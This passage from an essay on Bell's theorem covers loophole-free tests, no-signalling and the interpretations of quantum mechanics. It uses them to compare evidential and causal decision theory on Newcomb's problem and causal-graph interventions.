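If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is zero and the second is +2 or −2. The total is therefore +2 or −2 on every run, and its average over many runs, S, must lie between −2 and 2.

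Nobody can measure all four products on one run, because each detector has only one setting at a time. Experimenters average each product over the runs in which they chose that pair of settings, and add up the four averages. This gives the right answer if the reading at one detector does not depend on the setting at the other, and if the runs with each pair of settings are a fair sample of all the runs. The second condition follows from statistical independence, the assumption that the particles' prior state is uncorrelated with the settings the experimenters choose.

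The limit of 2 also applies to detectors that behave randomly, as long as the particles' state sets the probability of each reading and the two readings are independent given that state. A, A′, B and B′ then stand for average readings, which can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The total changes linearly with each average, so it is largest when each is either +1 or −1, and there it is never more than 2.

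Quantum mechanics predicts a larger value. For one standard entangled state, the average product of the two readings is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the directions of measurement. Gill puts the near detector's settings at 0° and 90° and the distant detector's at 225° and 135°. Three of the average products are then 0.707 and the fourth is −0.707. The fourth enters with a minus sign, so

S = 0.707 + 0.707 + 0.707 − (−0.707) = 2.828

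The exact figure is 2√2, and Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum state can exceed it. At this value, the readings agree in 85.4% of runs for three of the pairs of settings and disagree in 85.4% for the fourth. Under any local explanation, the readings follow this pattern of agreement and disagreement in at most 75% of runs, averaged over the four pairs.

### Closing the loopholes

Stuart Freedman and Clauser found a violation of a Bell inequality in 1972, in an experiment that ran for 200 hours. Ten years later, Alain Aspect's group in France found a much clearer violation, then repeated the test while switching each detector's setting too fast for a light-speed signal to reach the other detector in time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004), every test before 2015 left open at least one of two loopholes. If the detectors are too close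 together, an ordinary signal might let one measurement affect the other. If the detectors miss many particles, the ones they register may not be typical.

Three groups closed both loopholes in 2015. One, at Delft in the Netherlands, entangled electron spins in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart, a distance light crosses in about 4.3 microseconds. The group entangled each spin with a photon and sent the two photons to a station between the laboratories. A particular result there showed that the spins had become entangled with each other. The group counted every run with that result, so lost photons could not bias the sample. Over 245 such runs, S was 2.42 ± 0.20.

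The groups in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, sent entangled photons to highly efficient detectors. They used less strongly entangled states because Philippe Eberhard had shown in 1993 that these reduce the required detector efficiency from about 82% to 67%. They tested a Bell inequality related to CHSH that uses only the detections of one of the two possible results.

Gill, Helland and Jongejan (2026), in *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof and the results*, collect the main figures, along with those of a later test in Munich. The p-value is the probability of seeing a violation at least as large as the one observed if a local explanation were true:

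| Test | Entangled systems | Distance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delft, 2015 | Electron spins in diamond | 1,280 m | 0.039 |
| Vienna, 2015 | Photons | 58 m | 3.74 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Boulder, 2015 | Photons | 184.9 m | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Munich, 2017 | Rubidium atoms | 398 m | 2.57 × 10⁻⁹ (0.07 as Gill recalculates it) |

The Delft result would be weak evidence by itself, and so would the Munich result if Gill is right. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the results of the two photon tests. In 2022, Aspect, Clauser and Anton Zeilinger shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for experiments with entangled photons. In 2023, another group obtained a loophole-free violation with superconductors.

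Statistical independence is harder to secure. Experimenters have chosen the settings using light from stars in the Milky Way, then light from distant quasars, and in 2018 the choices of about 100,000 volunteers. The Boulder group combined random bits with digits of π and data from films and television programmes. It is still logically possible that something in the remote past arranged all these choices to suit the particles. The Delft group holds that its design rules out a link between the settings and the particles' hidden state. Gill and colleagues report that the Munich group rejects the reasoning behind that claim, and that the Boulder group thinks no experiment can completely exclude such a link.

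### Why the correlation cannot carry a message

Let x be the setting at the near detector and a its reading, and let y and b be the setting and reading at the distant one. No-signalling means that the choice of setting at one detector leaves the probabilities of the readings at the other unchanged:

P(b|x, y) = P(b|y)

The probabilities for Mermin's device show how this can be true although the readings are correlated:

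| | Same positions: distant red | Same positions: distant green | Different positions: distant red | Different positions: distant green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near red | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Near green | 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Someone at the distant detector who cannot see the near lamp observes only the column totals. Turning the near switch moves probability within a column but never changes its total. The same is true at any other angle. If the lamps agree with probability p, both are red with probability p/2, and the distant lamp is red while the near lamp is green with probability (1 − p)/2. These add up to 1/2 whatever p is.

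Eberhard in 1978, and GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber in 1980, proved the result for quantum mechanics in general. The theory represents each possible reading by an operator, a mathematical object that gives the reading's probability when one combines it with the state of the pair, ψ. Let M(a|x) be the operator for reading a at setting x, and N(b|y) the one for reading b at setting y. The proof has three steps:

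1. P(a, b|x, y) = ⟨ψ| M(a|x) ⊗ N(b|y) |ψ⟩. The sign ⊗ means that M acts only on the near particle and N only on the distant one.
2. Σ over a of M(a|x) = I, for every x. The near detector is certain to give some reading, so the operators for its possible readings add up to I, the operator that changes nothing.
3. P(b|x, y) = Σ over a of P(a, b|x, y) = ⟨ψ| I ⊗ N(b|y) |ψ⟩. The setting x has dropped out.

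This holds for every entangled state and any number of settings, but the first step assumes that whatever happens at the near detector acts only on the near particle. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* states this condition as the absence of non-local interactions in the equation that governs the particles. The theorem therefore shows that entanglement alone gives nobody a way to send a message. Someone who already suspected a direct physical interaction between the detectors could still reject the theorem's assumption.

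The near *reading* does give information about the distant one. If both switches are in position 1 and the near lamp flashes red, the distant lamp is certain to flash red too. But nobody can make the near lamp flash red. Mermin (1985), in *Is the Moon there when nobody looks?*, quotes a letter in which the director of a Californian think tank told a US defence official that control over the effect would give submarines a communication system that no enemy could jam. Mermin replies that the near switch makes no difference to the pattern of flashes at the distant detector. The correlation appears only when somebody compares the two records.

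### A weaker condition than local causality

Let λ be the complete state of the pair before the measurements, including anything that physicists have not discovered. Bell's principle of local causality, applied to the two detectors, requires that

P(a, b|x, y, λ) = P(a|x, λ) · P(b|y, λ)

Jon Jarrett showed in the 1980s that this combines two conditions, to which Shimony gave their usual names:

- Parameter independence: P(b|x, y, λ) = P(b|y, λ), and likewise for a. Once the complete state is given, the setting at one detector makes no difference to the probabilities at the other.
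- Outcome independence: P(a, b|x, y, λ) = P(a|x, y, λ) · P(b|x, y, λ). Once the complete state and both settings are given, neither reading is evidence about the other.

Outcome independence splits the joint probability into two factors, and parameter independence then removes the other detector's setting from each factor. Anyone who accepts the experimental results, statistical independence and the assumption that each measurement has a single result must reject outcome independence, parameter independence or both.

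If the quantum state is the complete state, parameter independence holds and outcome independence fails. For example, when Mermin's switches match, both lamps are red with probability 1/2, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities gives 1/4. In the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, outcome independence holds and parameter independence fails. The theory adds definite particle positions, which together with the settings determine every reading, so learning one reading cannot change the probability of the other. But the reading at one detector can depend on the setting at the other.

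No-signalling looks like parameter independence with λ left out, but it is weaker. To get the probabilities that experimenters observe, one averages over the hidden states:

P(b|x, y) = Σ over λ of P(λ) · P(b|x, y, λ)

If the near setting makes no difference for any λ, it makes none to the average, but the average can also stay the same when the setting makes a difference for every λ. Suppose a hidden fair coin and a near switch together determine the colour of a distant lamp. On heads, the lamp is red if the switch is in position 1 and green if it is in position 2. On tails, the colours are reversed. Turning the switch changes the lamp's colour whichever way the coin landed, but the lamp is red half the time in either position, so only an agent who could see the coin could use the switch to send a message.

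In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, the particles' unknown positions play the same role as the coin. Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, mention that if the positions ever departed from their usual statistical distribution, an experimenter could in principle signal. Myrvold, Genovese and Shimony (2024), in *Notes to Bell's Theorem*, conclude more generally that if such a theory is true and nobody can signal, agents must know too little about the underlying state to predict readings better than quantum mechanics does. Some critics find it suspicious that an influence should be hidden so exactly, a complaint known in the literature on causal models as fine-tuning.

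No-signalling also permits correlations stronger than any in quantum mechanics. If the readings always agreed for three pairs of settings and always disagreed for the fourth, S would be 4, yet each reading could still be +1 half the time for every pair of settings. Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that, if no-signalling holds, a local explanation of the CHSH experiment exists exactly when the correlations satisfy every version of the inequality obtained by moving the minus sign.

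Many physicists think relativity requires only no-signalling, which would allow it to coexist peacefully with quantum mechanics. Bell thought the notion of signalling was far too vague for such an important role. To the claim that we cannot signal faster than light, he responded, "Who do we think we are?" He asked whether "we" included chemists or only physicists, plants or only animals, pocket calculators or only mainframe computers. The no-signalling theorem assumes that someone can choose the settings but not the readings, although both are events in pieces of apparatus. Cavalcanti (2016), in *Bell's theorem and the measurement problem*, finds a similar division in recent theories of quantum causation. One theory separates controllable settings from uncontrollable outcomes, and another separates observed from unobserved events.

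The vagueness is less of a problem in decision theory, which starts from an agent and the acts available to it. But a causal decision theorist needs to know what an act influences, and no-signalling rules out only the influences that an agent could use to send a message. It leaves open whether there are others.

### What each interpretation gives up

The experiments do not show which of Bell's assumptions is false. The main responses are these:

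| Response | Account of the correlation | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Non-local causation | What happens at one detector influences the reading at the other | The rule that no influence travels faster than light |
| Retrocausality | The settings influence the particles' earlier state | The rule that causes come before their effects |
| Superdeterminism | Something in the past fixed both the settings and the particles' state | Statistical independence |
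| Acausal correlation | The correlation is a law of nature with no cause behind it | The rule that every correlation has a causal explanation |
| Many worlds | Every possible reading occurs, each in its own branch of the world | The assumption that a measurement has one result |

The de Broglie–Bohm theory is the leading example of non-local causation. The velocity of each particle depends on where its partner is at the same moment, however far away. The theory therefore needs a single "now" that applies everywhere, which relativity does not provide.

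Most retrocausal theories also reject statistical independence, since the settings affect the particles' earlier state. Evans and colleagues defend this option by comparing the entangled pair with a single photon that meets two polarisers in turn. The cos² rule holds there too, but nobody finds it mysterious, because the first polariser affects the photon on its way to the second. They argue that if the physics has certain symmetries, a similar chain of influence could run back from one detector to the source and then forward to the other detector. They think anyone who denies the symmetries should give a reason. Friederich (2025), in *Reproducing EPR correlations without superluminal signalling*, offers a variant with probabilities that run backwards in time but leave the particles' state uncorrelated with the settings. Local causality fails in this model, but nobody can change the past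 or send a signal by choosing a setting.

Superdeterminism has few supporters. Shimony, Horne and Clauser objected in 1976 that scientists who took such hidden links seriously without a specific mechanism could dismiss the result of any randomised experiment. Bell agreed in substance. He imagined a machine that fixes the measurement setting according to whether the millionth digit of some quantity is odd or even, and thought it reasonable to assume that this digit has nothing to do with the particles. Sabine Hossenfelder and Tim Palmer replied in 2020 that a future theory might exclude all the initial conditions that lack the required correlations, so no special arrangement would be needed. Their reply shows that the position is coherent but gives little reason to expect such a theory.

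People who accept acausal correlations reject Reichenbach's principle that two correlated events are either cause and effect or have a common cause that screens them off. Cavalcanti describes a less drastic option, developed with colleagues, that keeps the requirement of a common cause and drops only the requirement that it screen off the correlation. The preparation of the pair would then still be the common cause of the two readings, even though they remain correlated given that preparation. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has argued that a correlation that follows from a law cannot be an accident, so it must reflect some causal connection. Ahmed and Caulton answer that this follows only if "accident" means a correlation without a causal explanation, which would make the argument circular.

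Another common suggestion is to give up "realism". In 2014 Gill wanted to keep locality and freely chosen settings but deny that unperformed measurements have definite results. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* objects that giving up predetermined results is not enough, because the CHSH inequality also follows for theories in which the results are random. The objection is sound if realism means only that results are fixed in advance. In the 2026 paper, however, Gill calls the choice between locality and realism a false dichotomy and accepts irreducible, non-local randomness.

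### Bets on the distant reading

For one large class of decisions, an agent need not choose between these interpretations. Suppose that it knows the distant setting y, can choose the near setting x, and will receive a payoff u(b) that depends only on the distant reading. The evidential value of each setting is

V(x) = Σ over b of P(b|x, y) · u(b) = Σ over b of P(b|y) · u(b)

The second equality is no-signalling. The agent's choice is no news about the distant reading, so every setting has the same value under EDT.

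CDT gives the same figure. If the near setting does not influence the distant reading, each dependency hypothesis gives that reading the same probability whatever the agent does, and the average over hypotheses is P(b|y). An agent that accepts the de Broglie–Bohm theory thinks its setting does influence the reading for particular positions of the particles. But it doesn't know the positions, and the effects cancel when it averages over them, as with the hidden coin. The theories could disagree only for an agent with a stranger combination of beliefs: that its setting influences the distant reading, and that a separate, non-causal correlation between its choice and the hidden state exactly masks this influence.

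One could try to build Newcomb's problem with Mermin's device in place of the Being. The distant switch stays in position 1, and an assistant puts the million in box 2 if and only if the distant lamp flashes red. The agent takes only box 2 by turning the near switch to position 1, and takes both boxes by turning it to position 2. The chance that box 2 is full is 1/2 in either case, so the entangled pair predicts the choice no better than a coin toss. EDT and CDT both value taking only box 2 at $500,000 and taking both boxes at $501,000, so both recommend taking both. The example shows that an extra payment for choosing a particular setting does not make the theories disagree.

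The distant setting, y, has to be held fixed because another person might be choosing it. If that person were the agent's psychological twin, the agent's choice would be evidence about y. For some entangled states the probability of the distant reading varies with y, so the choice could also be evidence about that reading, but only because the twins think alike.

The agent's choice of setting can matter when the payoff depends on both readings. Suppose the agent wins $100 if the two lamps flash the same colour, and the distant switch is again in position 1. By the observed frequencies, position 1 at the near detector is worth $100, and positions 2 and 3 are worth $25 each. The choice of setting is now strong evidence about whether the lamps will match, although it is still no evidence about the colour of the distant lamp. EDT uses these values directly. CDT uses them only if the agent's beliefs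 about causes lead to the same probabilities, which they may not. For example, a superdeterminist might set both switches and believe that the particles carry instructions it cannot influence. If it holds its credences about those instructions fixed, as CDT requires, the bets on the three pairs of different positions must be worth at least $100 in total, whereas the observed frequencies make them worth $75.

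## Conditioning on an act and intervening with it (1994 to 2026)

In tests of Bell inequalities, experimenters use random devices to choose the settings so that nothing at the particles' source can influence the choice. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent's choice comes from a brain state that the Being examined earlier, so the choice is evidence about what is in box 2. Since the 1990s philosophers have used causal graphs, which philosophers and computer scientists developed for inferring causes from data, to state this difference exactly.

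### The smoking gene as a graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's direct causes are its parents. The central part of the graph for Fred, who is deciding whether to smoke, is

smoking ← gene → cancer

Multiplying the probabilities of each variable given its parents yields the probability of any combination:

P(gene, smoking, cancer) = P(gene) · P(smoking|gene) · P(cancer|gene)

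In Fred's population, 8% of people carry the gene. Five in six carriers smoke, as do 29% of everyone else. For simplicity, suppose all carriers get cancer and nobody else does. Someone who learns that a person smokes should put the probability of cancer at 0.2, because smoking is a sign of the gene.

Now suppose that an experimenter tosses a coin for each person and makes them smoke or abstain accordingly. The gene no longer affects who smokes, so the arrow from gene to smoking disappears, and so does the factor P(smoking|gene). This is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

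P(cancer|do(smoke)) = Σ over gene of P(gene) · P(cancer|gene) = 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0 = 0.08

| | Smoke | Do not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| P(cancer given the act) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(cancer given do(the act)) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Expected utility using the first row | −19 | −2 |
| Expected utility using the second row | −7 | −8 |

The last two rows are the evidential and causal values calculated earlier for Fred. An intervention removes only the arrows *into* the act, so if smoking did cause cancer, the arrow from smoking to cancer would stay, and P(cancer|do(smoke)) would include the added risk.

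### Treating a choice as an intervention

In 1994 Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, used these graphs to argue that much of the debate between EDT and CDT was misplaced. On their proposal everybody can use Jeffrey's formula. The two sides get different answers because one conditions on an act, and the other on an intervention that brings the act about. They model the intervention as an extra variable:

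intervention → smoking ← gene → cancer

The proposal relies on the causal Markov condition, a generalisation of Reichenbach's principle about common causes. Under this condition, every variable is independent of everything except its effects, given its parents. The intervention has no parents in this graph and does not cause the gene or cancer, so it is independent of both. An agent that conditions on intervening to smoke therefore gets 0.08.

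Stern points out in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* that Pearl's version is slightly different, because his do(smoke) is a special kind of supposition, whereas Glymour and Meek condition on an ordinary event. The two methods give the same figure in Fred's case.

Newcomb's problem has a graph of the same shape, in which the brain state causes both the prediction and the choice. An intervention on the choice removes the arrow from the brain state to the choice. The credence that box 2 is full is then the same for both acts, so Jeffrey's formula recommends taking both boxes. On this account, a one-boxer and a two-boxer can accept the same rule of choice and disagree about a matter of fact, namely whether a person who decides is intervening. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) extended the proposal to stranger cases involving crystal balls and time travellers.

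### Predictable choosers

If deciding were always intervening, nobody could predict decisions from a person's brain state, and the Being's guesses would be uncorrelated with what players did. Its excellent record is therefore strong evidence that most players were not intervening. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern grants that a player has no reason to think she is an exception.

Stern describes a possible reply. A choice is genuine only if it is independent of the other factors in the problem, and standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this reply, the player should choose as if she is intervening, even if she is nearly sure that she is not.

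Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, considers agents who are only partly confident that they are intervening. Suppose a player has credence c that she is intervening, whichever choice she makes, and the Being is right 99% of the time about people who are not intervening. Taking one box instead of two then raises her credence in a full box by (1 − c) × 0.98. Jeffrey's formula favours taking one box if this increase is more than 0.001, so it favours taking both only if she is at least about 99.9% sure that she is intervening.

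Schwarz argues in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (2017) that the required interventions may not exist. The Being might make mistakes only because it reads brain states imperfectly, while the brain state fully determines the choice. The choice then has no independent cause through which anyone could intervene, yet the player still has to decide. Schwarz notes that robots also face decisions, though almost nobody thinks their choices are free of prior causes.

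Even when an intervention exists, it may not be something the agent does. For example, random electrical fluctuations in a player's muscles might sometimes make her take one box. These are interventions in the technical sense, because they are independent of the brain state that the Being examined. But she does not control them, so their expected utility is no guide to what she should choose.

A further problem, which Schwarz credits to Stern, arises when an agent is unsure of the chances. Suppose it knows that smoking does not cause cancer and gives credence 0.5 to each of two hypotheses. On the first, the chance that it will intervene to smoke and the chance that it will get cancer are both 0.9. On the second, both are 0.1. The two events are independent under each hypothesis. But intervening to smoke would raise the agent's credence in the first hypothesis to 0.9, and its credence in cancer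 to

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Intervening not to smoke would lower the agent's credence in cancer to 0.18. So conditioning on an intervention can still lead an agent to act on a correlation it knows is not causal.

Something similar can happen when an agent already knows an effect of its choice. In Stern's example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be born underweight. Underweight babies are more likely to survive if smoking caused the low weight than if a genetic condition did. Taking up smoking would not cure the condition, but it would be evidence that the baby does not have it, even if her choice is an intervention, because smoking would be another explanation for the low weight.

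We can solve the problem of the uncertain chances by averaging over the two hypotheses about them with the agent's *present* credences, as Lewis and Skyrms did. The credence in cancer is then 0.5 for both acts. Schwarz adds that this makes the intervention redundant. If box 2 is full on one hypothesis and empty on the other, the average favours taking both boxes whether or not the choice is an intervention. Causal graphs remain useful for spelling out dependency hypotheses.

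Stern tries to save the original proposal by restricting the chances of choices. On the strictest version, a choice is the agent's own only if each option has the same chance just before the agent decides. The agent's choice would then give it no evidence about which hypothesis is true. Stern finds this view attractive but does not claim to have established it. But if every genuine choice had equal chances whatever had happened before, no Being could predict such choices better than a coin toss, and Newcomb's problem could arise only for people who were not really choosing.

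### Choosing a setting and choosing a reading

Causal decision theorists who rely on graphs need the causal Markov condition, and entangled particles seem to violate it. If neither particle's measurement result causes the other's, their common causes should screen the results off from each other, but the quantum state of the pair does not. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defend the condition as part of the idea that people can use causes to manipulate effects. Suárez and San Pedro (2008), in *Causal Markov, Robustness and the Quantum Correlations*, report that Hausman and Woodward think the condition does not apply to the quantum case. Their reasons are that nobody can intervene on a result, because nobody can control the first one, and that the two particles form a single system with no separate mechanism at each end.

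Suárez and San Pedro reply that experimenters do control the settings, and that this is sometimes enough to control the probability of a reading. Suppose the first experimenter measures a particle's spin, finds "up" and tells the second. For the state Suárez and San Pedro discuss, the second experimenter can then measure in the same direction and be certain of getting "down", or choose another direction and give "down" a different probability.

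The reply shows that some interventions are possible, but the second experimenter has to wait for an ordinary message, and the first gains no control over anything at the other end. When the measurements are too far apart for a message to arrive in time, each experimenter can choose a setting but not the resulting reading, so "make the near lamp flash red" is not an option in anyone's decision problem.

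### Why a causal graph needs fine-tuning

Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, asked which causal graphs could produce the Bell correlations. They relied on faithfulness, or no fine-tuning, the principle that any independence in the data should follow from the shape of the graph, not from the probabilities having exactly the right values.

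The principle excludes cases like the hidden coin from the discussion of no-signalling. In that example, flipping the near switch always changed the distant lamp's colour, but nobody could use it to send a message because the coin was fair. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, the lamp would be red 60% of the time in position 1 and 40% in position 2, and someone could send a message with the switch. So the graph contains an arrow from switch to lamp, and the lamp's colour is statistically independent of the switch's position only because the coin is exactly fair.

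In a Bell test with settings x and y and readings a and b, x is independent of y, a is independent of y given x, and b is independent of x given y. Wood and Spekkens proved that no graph without loops can explain these facts and a violated Bell inequality unless it is fine-tuned:

1. The three independences imply that x is also independent of b, and y of a, when nothing else is given. Without fine-tuning, there can be no arrow or hidden common cause between x and y, between x and b, or between y and a.
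2. There can be no arrow from a to b, since a is causally connected to x and the arrow would make x correlated with b. The same reasoning rules out an arrow from b to a. The two readings must therefore be linked only by a hidden common cause, λ.
3. There can be no arrow from a reading back to its own setting, because through λ it would make that setting correlated with the distant reading.
4. Every graph that remains gives P(a, b|x, y) = Σ over λ of P(λ) · P(a|x, λ) · P(b|y, λ). This formula implies the Bell inequalities, which the experiments violate.

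The theorem counts equally against faster-than-light influence, superdeterminism and retrocausal models without loops. Superdeterminists cannot even describe no-signalling as a fact about what happens when somebody intervenes on a setting, so they must treat it as another observed independence that the past happens to produce.

Faithfulness is a fallible guide to the best explanation. Pearl compares it to seeing a chair and inferring that there is one chair, rather than two placed so that one hides the other. Fine-tuning may also have an explanation. In Antony Valentini's version of the de Broglie–Bohm theory, the particles' positions settled long ago into the distribution that hides the influences, much as a gas settles into equilibrium. Wood and Spekkens suggest replacing the ordinary probabilities in causal graphs with quantum ones. This might explain the correlations without fine-tuning,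 but they say such models still need a convincing interpretation.

Friederich accepts fine-tuning and uses statistical independence to provide it. In this model, the causal arrows run backwards in time, from the settings and readings to the earlier state of the pair, which makes that state a common effect of the readings. Looking only at runs with a particular state can make the readings correlated, just as knowing the baby's low weight made its two possible causes correlated.

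The calculation is short. The model treats the two readings as independent fair coin tosses and allows four possible entangled states. Let p be the probability with which quantum mechanics says the readings agree for one of these states. The model sets the probability of that state at p/2 if the readings agree and (1 − p)/2 if they disagree. Two of the four equally likely pairs of readings agree and two disagree, so the overall probability of the state is

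¼ × (p/2 + p/2 + (1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)/2) = ¼

The settings affect p, but p cancels, so nobody can influence the earlier state by choosing a setting. Among runs with that state, the readings agree with probability p, as they should. Friederich also considers a case without the tuning, in which the state occurs exactly when the near reading matches a colour determined by the distant setting. An experimenter at the distant detector could then use the setting to control the near lamp. Friederich concedes that it is odd for every arrow into a state that experimenters prepared in the past to come from the future. The model makes the fine-tuning less arbitrary, because scientists have other reasons to believe in statistical independence, but it doesn't explain why the probabilities cancel.

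### Two kinds of correlation

Newcomb's problem and the entangled pair both involve a correlation with something the agent cannot influence in any ordinary way, but the correlations differ in two respects:

| | Newcomb's problem | Entangled pair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's act | Take one box or both | Choose the near setting |
| The event it cannot reach | Box 2 is full | The distant lamp is red |
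| Probability of that event given each act | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| If an independent random device chooses the act | The correlation disappears | The two readings are still correlated |

If a player of Newcomb's game decides by tossing a coin that the Being cannot foresee, box 2 is as likely to be full when the coin tells her to take one box as when it tells her to take both. (Under Nozick's rules, the Being leaves the box empty if it foresees that she will toss a coin.) In a Bell test, by contrast, the readings violate the inequality even when random devices choose both settings. The choice of setting affects how often the two readings match, but it does not change the probabilities of the distant reading on its own.

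The no-signalling condition, P(b|x, y) = P(b|y), is a statement about conditional probabilities, which are what EDT uses, so EDT and CDT agreed about bets on the distant reading. No-signalling therefore does not support CDT over EDT, even though CDT tells agents to ignore correlations they cannot use to affect anything, such as those between distant entangled particles.

The no-signalling theorem is also no argument against one-boxing. It applies to an agent's choice only if the choice is treated like a setting, independent of the common past. If the choice in Newcomb's problem were independent in this way, it would be no evidence about the box, and EDT would also recommend taking both. If the choice is not independent, an ordinary common cause can correlate it with the box without anyone sending a signal. A player could try to send a message to yesterday by taking one box for "yes" and two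 for "no". The Being might have known her answer yesterday, but only because it could already read it in her brain. If she let a coin choose the message this morning, the box would contain no information about it.

A causal decision theorist can still argue that the coin test identifies the correlations worth acting on. Students who study because of a coin toss are still more likely to pass their exams, but players who take one box because of a coin toss are no more likely to find the million. This is a good argument that taking one box does not *cause* the million to be there. It does not show that only causes matter, because a player who deliberates is not tossing a coin, and her choice is still evidence about what is in the box.

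### Causation from the agent's standpoint

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that causal dependence is evidential dependence as it appears to an agent deliberating about what to do. Both sides of the debate between evidential and causal decision theory usually assume that the two kinds of dependence are different. Cavalcanti describes the wider picture behind Price's view, in which causation belongs to an agent's perspective within the world, and a complete description of the world from no particular perspective might not mention it.

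Price takes Lewis's account of chance as his model. Lewis held that someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should normally have credence 0.5 in heads. He made an exception for someone with, say, a reliable crystal ball, who should rely on the ball instead. Ned Hall proposed dropping the exception and holding that where crystal balls work, the chances themselves are strange.

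Price extends Hall's proposal to causation. If a player's choice is still evidence about the box when she deliberates, then the causation in Newcomb's problem is strange, and CDT should recommend taking one box, as EDT does. In more realistic cases, Price thinks evidentialists should agree with causal theorists. Price also finds a tension in Lewis's position. A crystal ball might show how a coin would land given each of the agent's possible acts. Telling the agent to trust the ball then amounts to recommending EDT, which Lewis rejected.

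One attraction of this view is that it explains why agents should care about causes. Price expects experts to object that it is a verbal trick, since renaming a link cannot make an irrational act rational. The coin test gives this objection some force. Scientists use random assignment to distinguish acts that raise the chance of success, such as studying for an exam, from acts that only accompany it. If the link between choice and box also counts as causal, "cause" no longer marks a difference that experiments can detect. Price could answer that a player who tosses a coin is no longer deliberating, so her case is no evidence about a player who is. But then randomised experiments would no longer reliably show what counts as a cause for someone making a decision.

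Wood and Spekkens report Price's observation that reversing the arrows that lead into the settings turns a superdeterministic model of entangled particles into a retrocausal one. If causal arrows reflect the standpoint of someone who chooses the setting, they should start from the setting, which favours the retrocausal model. Someone who thinks that causal arrows exist independently of agents needs another reason to choose between the two models.

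### Comparing theories across a population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often say that one theory does better than another without defining "better". Sjölander works with structural equations, which make each variable a function of its parents and an error term that stands for every other influence. An agent is one complete set of error terms, ε. Each agent also has its own model of the world, m, which may be wrong. Write U for utility, A for the act and U(a) for the utility that would result if an intervention set the act to a. The definitions are then:

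- EDT: choose the a with the highest E(U|A = a; m), the expected utility among people who do a.
- CDT: choose the a with the highest E(U(a); m), the expected utility if an intervention made everybody do a.
- Personal decision theory (PDT), Sjölander's own proposal: choose the a with the highest E(U(a, ε)|ε; m), the utility that this particular agent expects to get from doing a.

Sjölander compares the theories from the standpoint of a policy-maker who wants the highest average utility and can get a whole population to follow one theory. The main results assume that the agents' models are correct about whatever their theory requires them to calculate, and that the theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends. Then EDT and CDT each recommend the same act to everybody, CDT does at least as well as EDT, and PDT does at least as well as any theory.

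For example, suppose 60% of people would be happy only if they smoked and 40% only if they did not. If everybody followed CDT, they would all smoke and 60% would be happy, whereas if everybody followed PDT, each person would do what suits them and all would be happy. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a correct model for PDT predicts exactly what the agent would get from each act, leaving the agent with no uncertainty. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would know whether box 2 was full, and anybody who knows that should take both boxes, even according to EDT.

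PDT's optimality is not guaranteed in Newcomb's problem, because the second assumption can fail there. The predictor may respond to a player's decision theory, which then affects the player's winnings directly. PDT and CDT both recommend taking two boxes, and EDT recommends one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a "both" prediction would rise if players followed CDT instead of EDT. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Sjölander's verdict is that CDT and PDT do better than EDT when

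Δ < x/z

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, changing people's decision theory would not change its predictions, so Δ is zero and following CDT earns each person $1,000 more. If the predictor can tell which theory people follow, and predicts "both" for 99% of those who follow CDT and 1% of those who follow EDT, Δ is 0.98. Average winnings are then the same as in the earlier comparison of one-boxers with two-boxers, and people who follow EDT win far more.

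This makes the dispute over who ends up richer more precise, because a predictor can be very accurate about the existing population and still have a Δ of zero. Two-boxers who distinguish a good disposition from a rational act can accept the calculation, since it shows only which theory a policy-maker should teach before the predictions. The intervention changes the player's way of deciding, as in functional decision theory, and this can affect the prediction even though the final choice cannot.

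## A bet on entangled particles: Cavalcanti's argument (2010)

EDT and CDT agree about bets on a distant reading alone, so a quantum version of Newcomb's problem needs a bet on both readings together. In a 1995 Cambridge thesis, *Quantum nonlocality*, Joseph Berkovitz argues that an experiment on entangled particles can realise a Newcomb problem. The agent in his example believes that the particles carry instructions uncorrelated with the settings. Ahmed and Caulton object in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* that this belief is demonstrably false, which makes the example no more realistic than one with a supernatural predictor.

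Cavalcanti directs his argument at people who know Bell's theorem. He outlined it in a talk, *Newcomb's problem and Bell's theorem* (2008), and published the full paper in a journal in 2010. Some physicists regard quantum states as summaries of the bets a rational agent should accept. Cavalcanti saw CDT as a threat to this view, because CDT makes bets depend on beliefs about causes. He set out to show that a causal decision theorist would bet against quantum mechanics in a game that an ordinary optics laboratory could run.

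### Causal probabilities as a hidden variable model

Suppose Alice chooses the setting x at the near detector and gets the reading a, while the distant detector has setting y and reading b. Under CDT, she should weight each pair of readings by its causal probability, P_c, which averages over the dependency hypotheses K using her present credences. Cavalcanti argues that it has the form

P_c(a, b|x, y) = Σ over K of P(K) · P(a|x, K) · P(b|y, K)

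Physicists call an explanation of a Bell test a local hidden variable model if it has this form, with the particles' hidden state λ in place of K. A pair of assumptions leads to the formula in each case:

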